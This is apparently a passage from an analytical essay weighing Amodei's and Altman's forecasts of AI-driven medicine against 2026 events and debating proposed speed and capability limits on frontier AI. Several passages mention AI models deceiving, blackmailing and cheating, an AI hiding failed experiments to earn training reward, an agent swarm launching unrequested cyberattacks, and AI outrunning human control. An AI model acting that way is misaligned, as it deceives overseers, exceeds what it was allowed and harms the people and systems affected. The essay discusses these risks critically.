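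AI has since acquired some of those skills. Long (2026) reports in *Anthropic moves into AI drug-making* that Cody Tranbarger, who ran the one-person biotech company Mithril Medicine, used Claude to coordinate contracts, deliveries and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. The order Erdil and Barnett predicted was also wrong for mathematics, where AI settled famous open problems while people were still doing most ordinary jobs. Their prediction may still hold for laboratory science, which requires manual work.

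### Cancer, ageing and other forecasts

Amodei's list of what a compressed century might bring includes reliable ways to prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease. He also expects "biological freedom", meaning people could control things like their weight, appearance and reproduction. He says the list doesn't come from any rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

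The numbers Amodei does give are less well supported than they look. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and he thinks a 95% reduction is possible. Falling 2% a year for a century would cut death rates by 87%, and reaching 95% at that pace would take about 148 years. He also expects a 95% fall in the number of people who get cancer. The trend in deaths can't establish that, because deaths also fall when better treatment saves people who already have the disease.

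The boldest forecast is that the human lifespan will double to 150. Amodei points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing early deaths. If half of a population dies at 5 and half at 75, its life expectancy is 40. Saving all the children would raise that to 75 without anyone living past 75. Preventing early deaths can't double life expectancy again, so the next doubling would require people to age more slowly.

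Amodei concedes the difference but says he is relying on the broad trend anyway. He adds that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles' long lives don't show how to extend a human's, and even a 50% gain in people would only raise a lifespan of 75 years to about 112. He also admits that if scientists did double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, they might not know it by then.

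### What happened in 2026

Amodei's framework implies that AI should advance fastest in fields where researchers don't have to wait for experiments. Mathematics fits this prediction well, because a computer can check a formal proof without a lab experiment. Results in biology have been more mixed.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN (October 2026) reported in "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people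 had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times (September 2026) reported in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" that Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts.

Whoever deserves the credit, the search took less than a day, and finding out what the system does was taking longer. Researchers were in a similar position early in the history of CRISPR, when they could see the sequences but didn't know what they were for. If people did steer the agents, the episode is weaker evidence that AI can make such discoveries by itself.

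Drug design shows a similar gap between thinking and testing. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described partnerships with six organisations developing medicines. In one, Long reports, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for treating food allergies in around a month, working almost autonomously. Early screening found 23 that did one of the two jobs the drug needs to do, and three of those beat the standard drug. At another partner, Claude drafted a regulatory document in four hours, which usually takes people about three months. Tranbarger's company, which Anthropic bought, took a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. But Anthropic doesn't expect to be ready for human trials before late 2028.

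Rentosertib, an AI-found drug for lung scarring, has got much further. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3" that it had started a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030.

Few AI-found drugs have reached human trials. According to Bilodeau (2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), those drugs tend to do better than traditional ones in Phase 1, but the advantage may not last. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, while later phases test whether a drug works. So AI may have become good at designing safe molecules before anyone has become good at choosing what those molecules should do. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. By November 2026, JRJ reported,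 regulators hadn't approved any drug designed entirely by AI.

Leiden told The Wall Street Journal that Vertex had about 50 AI companies work on its database of 10,000 compounds, and that none independently produced a working drug (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). This is evidence against the tools those companies were selling, but weaker evidence against the virtual biologist Amodei was forecasting, which could run its own experiments.

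### From a conditional forecast to "relics of the past"

In 2024, Amodei counted his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that might be. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". These dates are close to those in his aggressive 2024 timeline, and he may have thought that powerful AI was about to arrive. But he no longer said that a delay in AI would delay the cures. The omission matters more because he proposes slowing AI development in the same essay.

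He went further in a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November, before its shares went on sale. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compared this claim with his original essay, where he had set a different aim for each condition.

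| Condition | Aim in 2024 | Qualification in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Eliminate most of it | Rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Alzheimer's | Prevent it | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease | Treat it better | He didn't promise a cure |
| Mental illness | Cure or prevent most of it | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |

In the video, Amodei dropped all of these qualifications and the starting condition, and changed "could" to "will", though he kept "I think". He also said "if we do this right", but according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), that was about creating an "age of miracles". The claim is hard to square with his own earlier guess that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, because a disease isn't a relic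 if many people still can't get the cure.

The AI critic Gary Marcus collected the replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026). Dave Ricks, the CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, said that biology was still largely unmapped and that randomised trials in people were the slowest step. The medical researcher Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health, called the goal impossible within ten years. Another commenter looked at the 20 most recently approved drugs and found a median of 10 years between the first human test and approval. At that pace, a drug would already have to be in human trials to meet Amodei's deadline. Amodei can answer that highly effective drugs would reach approval faster, but they would still have to be discovered first.

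Amodei had been much more cautious in August, three months before the video. He wrote then that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that AI companies hadn't yet delivered on their big promises (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He was cautious again after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could compress a century of progress into a decade, but that "all we have are early results" and that clinical trials would still take time (quoted in Open Magazine, *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*).

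## Safety as a condition of the benefits

Amodei's medical forecast, like the rest of "Machines of Loving Grace", depends on AI doing what people intend. He and Altman acknowledged risks in their 2024 essays but didn't examine them closely. By the end of November 2026, both were asking for limits on the technology their companies sell.

### What the 2024 essays assumed

Near the start of his essay, Amodei explained that he focuses on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, then set them aside to describe that future. But his optimism assumes that AI is aligned, and so does his framework, because the human constraints would limit only an aligned AI. A misaligned AI could test drugs on people without asking them or a regulator, so the framework implies that it would work faster in this respect.

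Misalignment could also spoil the benefits without causing a disaster. A virtual biologist rewarded in training for experiments that look successful might learn to disguise its failures. A million copies would then produce false results faster than people could check them.

Amodei thought change could come too fast even if alignment were solved. In a footnote, he wrote that the pace he described was probably close to the fastest society could absorb without "extreme turbulence".

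Altman was more confident. "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems," he wrote, in a line Axios quoted. His main example of a harm was disruption to jobs, and Axios noted that he didn't answer fears of AI turning on its makers. Among the good things he expected was that AI would eventually help build better AI.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei imagined 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He asked what a national security adviser should worry about:

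- The geniuses might be hostile and try to dominate the world.
- Terrorists might use them to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if they were peaceful.
- The sheer speed of change might destabilise society.

On the first danger, Amodei argued that nobody has to predict exactly how a model will go wrong. If models are capable, persistent and hard to control, some of their strange behaviour could become catastrophic. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game and that it wins by eliminating everyone else. He rejected the view that AI can't go wrong because companies train it to follow instructions, pointing out that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He also rejected the opposite view, that training will inevitably make AI seek power because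 power helps with almost any goal. He replied that this mistakes a theory for proof, since real models absorb many humanlike traits from text and don't simply pursue one goal.

Amodei thought humanity's odds were good. He asked for limited rules and said that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* described a difficulty with waiting for such evidence. In the AI 2027 scenario, one generation of AI is mostly aligned, the next is misaligned but not hostile, and the third actively works against people. Researchers would find no evidence of misalignment in the first generation because there would be none, so they would have only the second in which to discover the problem and respond.

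Over the following months, Amodei called for stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that he had previously favoured laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that posed serious cybersecurity risks, had changed this. He now wanted the government to regulate the most advanced models like aircraft, requiring tests and audits, and to have the power to block or reverse a release.

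In September, Amodei went beyond checks on finished models and called, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for companies to improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

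He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers an extra year or two and they used that time to improve alignment.

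His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
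3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Anthropic had decided in the meantime to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The law Amodei proposed would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

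### AI that builds better AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research better. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei called its likely effect "smaller than you might imagine". Two years later, recursive self-improvement was one of his two main reasons for slowing down.

The two claims are compatible. Amodei also predicted in the footnote that AI would "continue to get smarter quickly", and the limits he described were on progress outside AI. Researchers testing a cancer drug have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. Cyberattackers don't face these delays, because computers respond in milliseconds and attacks don't go through regulatory approval. An attacker may also need to succeed only once, while a drug has to work in many people without harming them. The same AI could therefore damage a computer network quickly even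 if it took a long time to cure cancer. Biological weapons are a less clear case, because someone would still have to make them.

Amodei changed his mind about how much the feedback loop of AI building better AI matters. In 2024 he gave it only a footnote. By January 2026, he was writing that the loop was "gathering steam" and might be only one or two years from AI building its successor on its own. In September he warned that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. His 2024 framework covered how fast a country of AI geniuses could help people, but not how fast they could get out of control.

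The framework also supports the case for slowing AI down. In the hypothetical drug project, once thinking was 100 times faster, speeding it up further saved almost no time. If medicine is like that, postponing the most extreme gains in intelligence would delay cures very little. Slowing AI before that point would delay them more, because researchers would get useful help with choosing and designing experiments later.

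A speed limit would add a limiting factor to AI research by law. Suppose the next generation of AI takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then take less than 12 months in total. A compulsory 90-day wait between generations would add about 27 months to the time needed for ten, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would add about four. The real delays would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during each wait. A waiting period also doesn't limit how big each improvement is.

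Nobody knows how fast the loop would run without such a law. If a shortage of compute holds AI research back, even unlimited researchers might speed it up only modestly. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported on doubts about Anthropic's claim that self-improvement may be close. Outsiders have had little data to judge that claim. In September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Those figures could show whether the loop is speeding up, provided someone outside the company checks them.

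### Altman's limit on how smart AI can get

Altman took longer to ask for a limit. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), he proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country have too much of it. He gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they satisfy short-term preferences very well at the expense of long-term ones.

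In July 2026, Altman was most worried about who would control AI. In an interview that Qiezi (2026) translated into Chinese as *Altman's latest interview*, he named "AI authoritarianism" as one of the biggest risks, meaning that a few people or companies might decide they needed to control the world. He added that whenever people had traded freedom for safety, they had ended up worse off in the long run. He proposed making AI abundant and available to everyone.

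Wide access would weaken a would-be dictator, but it wouldn't make a superintelligent system easier to control. Altman addressed that problem on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

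In 2025 Altman had treated alignment as the step before abundance, but he now thought that abundance might also require people to hold back some intelligence. Faisal quoted their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An honest, well-meaning AI might, for example, propose an economic plan too complicated for anyone to follow. People could approve it but couldn't judge whether it was what they wanted.

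Altman was open about disliking this conclusion. On a podcast released on 6 December, which Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he described himself as a natural "tech accelerationist" but said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well was "not super-high". According to the edited transcript in ifeng's Chinese-language *Sam Altman's latest interview* (2026), he also said the AI industry had implicitly offered the public material abundance in exchange for their freedom and their say over the future, which he said sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet.

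His proposal limits how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's speed limit restricts how quickly it improves. AI could still go far beyond human understanding under a speed limit, only later. A capability limit would prevent that for as long as it held, but companies could still race to reach it. Amodei expects less than Altman does from intelligence far above the human level, so he would give up less by accepting a capability limit.

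Downes (2026) was worried by the word "evolving" in the OpenAI proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, he called it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". He has a point if the companies can raise a limit whenever they judge their own safeguards adequate. The limit would be more meaningful if there were an agreed test that a company could fail.

### The dispute over the yardstick

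OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text from what comes before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A lower value of either means better predictions.

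The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Between those two points, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct fragment of text rose from about 37% to 47%. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do, so companies would have to set and measure any limit precisely.

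Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that perplexity was a good candidate for one such measure. He quoted someone at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right but preferred it to counting compute. Much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute would not account for.

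Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies train a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 show how much that stage can matter. The Rupture Brief noted that they have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

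Kaplan also argued that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so scores from different companies aren't comparable. A shared, secret test run by outsiders would make the scores comparable but wouldn't fix the other problems. OpenAI did suggest using other measurements alongside loss, so the criticism applies most to a limit based on perplexity alone.

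### Who should slow AI down

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a more basic objection, that nobody can separate AI's benefits from its dangers. Amodei agrees that the same intelligence can do great good and great harm. But in Part 2, he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Developers can test safeguards against misuse, look inside a model to see what it is doing, and hold it back if something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small".

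People can change the size of the risk, but they may not make it small. The total risk also depends heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose nine companies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth company. Amodei's argument therefore supports rules that bind every developer more than it supports trusting Anthropic.

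The columnist Parmy Olson considers Amodei's warning too weak. Amodei answers in Part 2 that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and the world would lose the benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The extra year or two he hoped for in September would still be a substantial delay, but Anthropic has announced a delay of only six weeks.

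The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the companies are already free to slow down. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause in September show that they can, though Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". One company's restraint may not last, because it loses customers if its rivals keep going, and the world gains little time. Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, but it may take a law to make its rivals do the same.

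In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the people running the companies should set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's September essay gives Karpf some support, because Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would suit whichever company was ahead.

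Amodei's best answer to the objection is his request for outside evaluators and binding legislation, which Part 2 developed after Karpf wrote. The objection applies more strongly to Altman. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's November proposal didn't name an outside verifier or a government overseer, although Altman said on the podcast a week later that governments would need to impose the limit. An agreement among a few companies about how much intelligence everyone else may have would also be in tension with his own warning about AI authoritarianism.

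Anthropic can also be accused of racing towards what it warns about. In January, Amodei wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up the company's work on its next models. In February, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, which sets its safety rules for more capable models, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

In Part 2, Amodei defends the strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a leading company adopts a good safety practice, its rivals have to copy it to attract employees and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and says those companies usually become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence suggests that safety practices spread, but it doesn't show that they reduce risk more than Anthropic's own progress increases it.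 The company's record on pausing also gives outsiders a reason to want the waiting period written into law, so that Anthropic couldn't drop it on its own.
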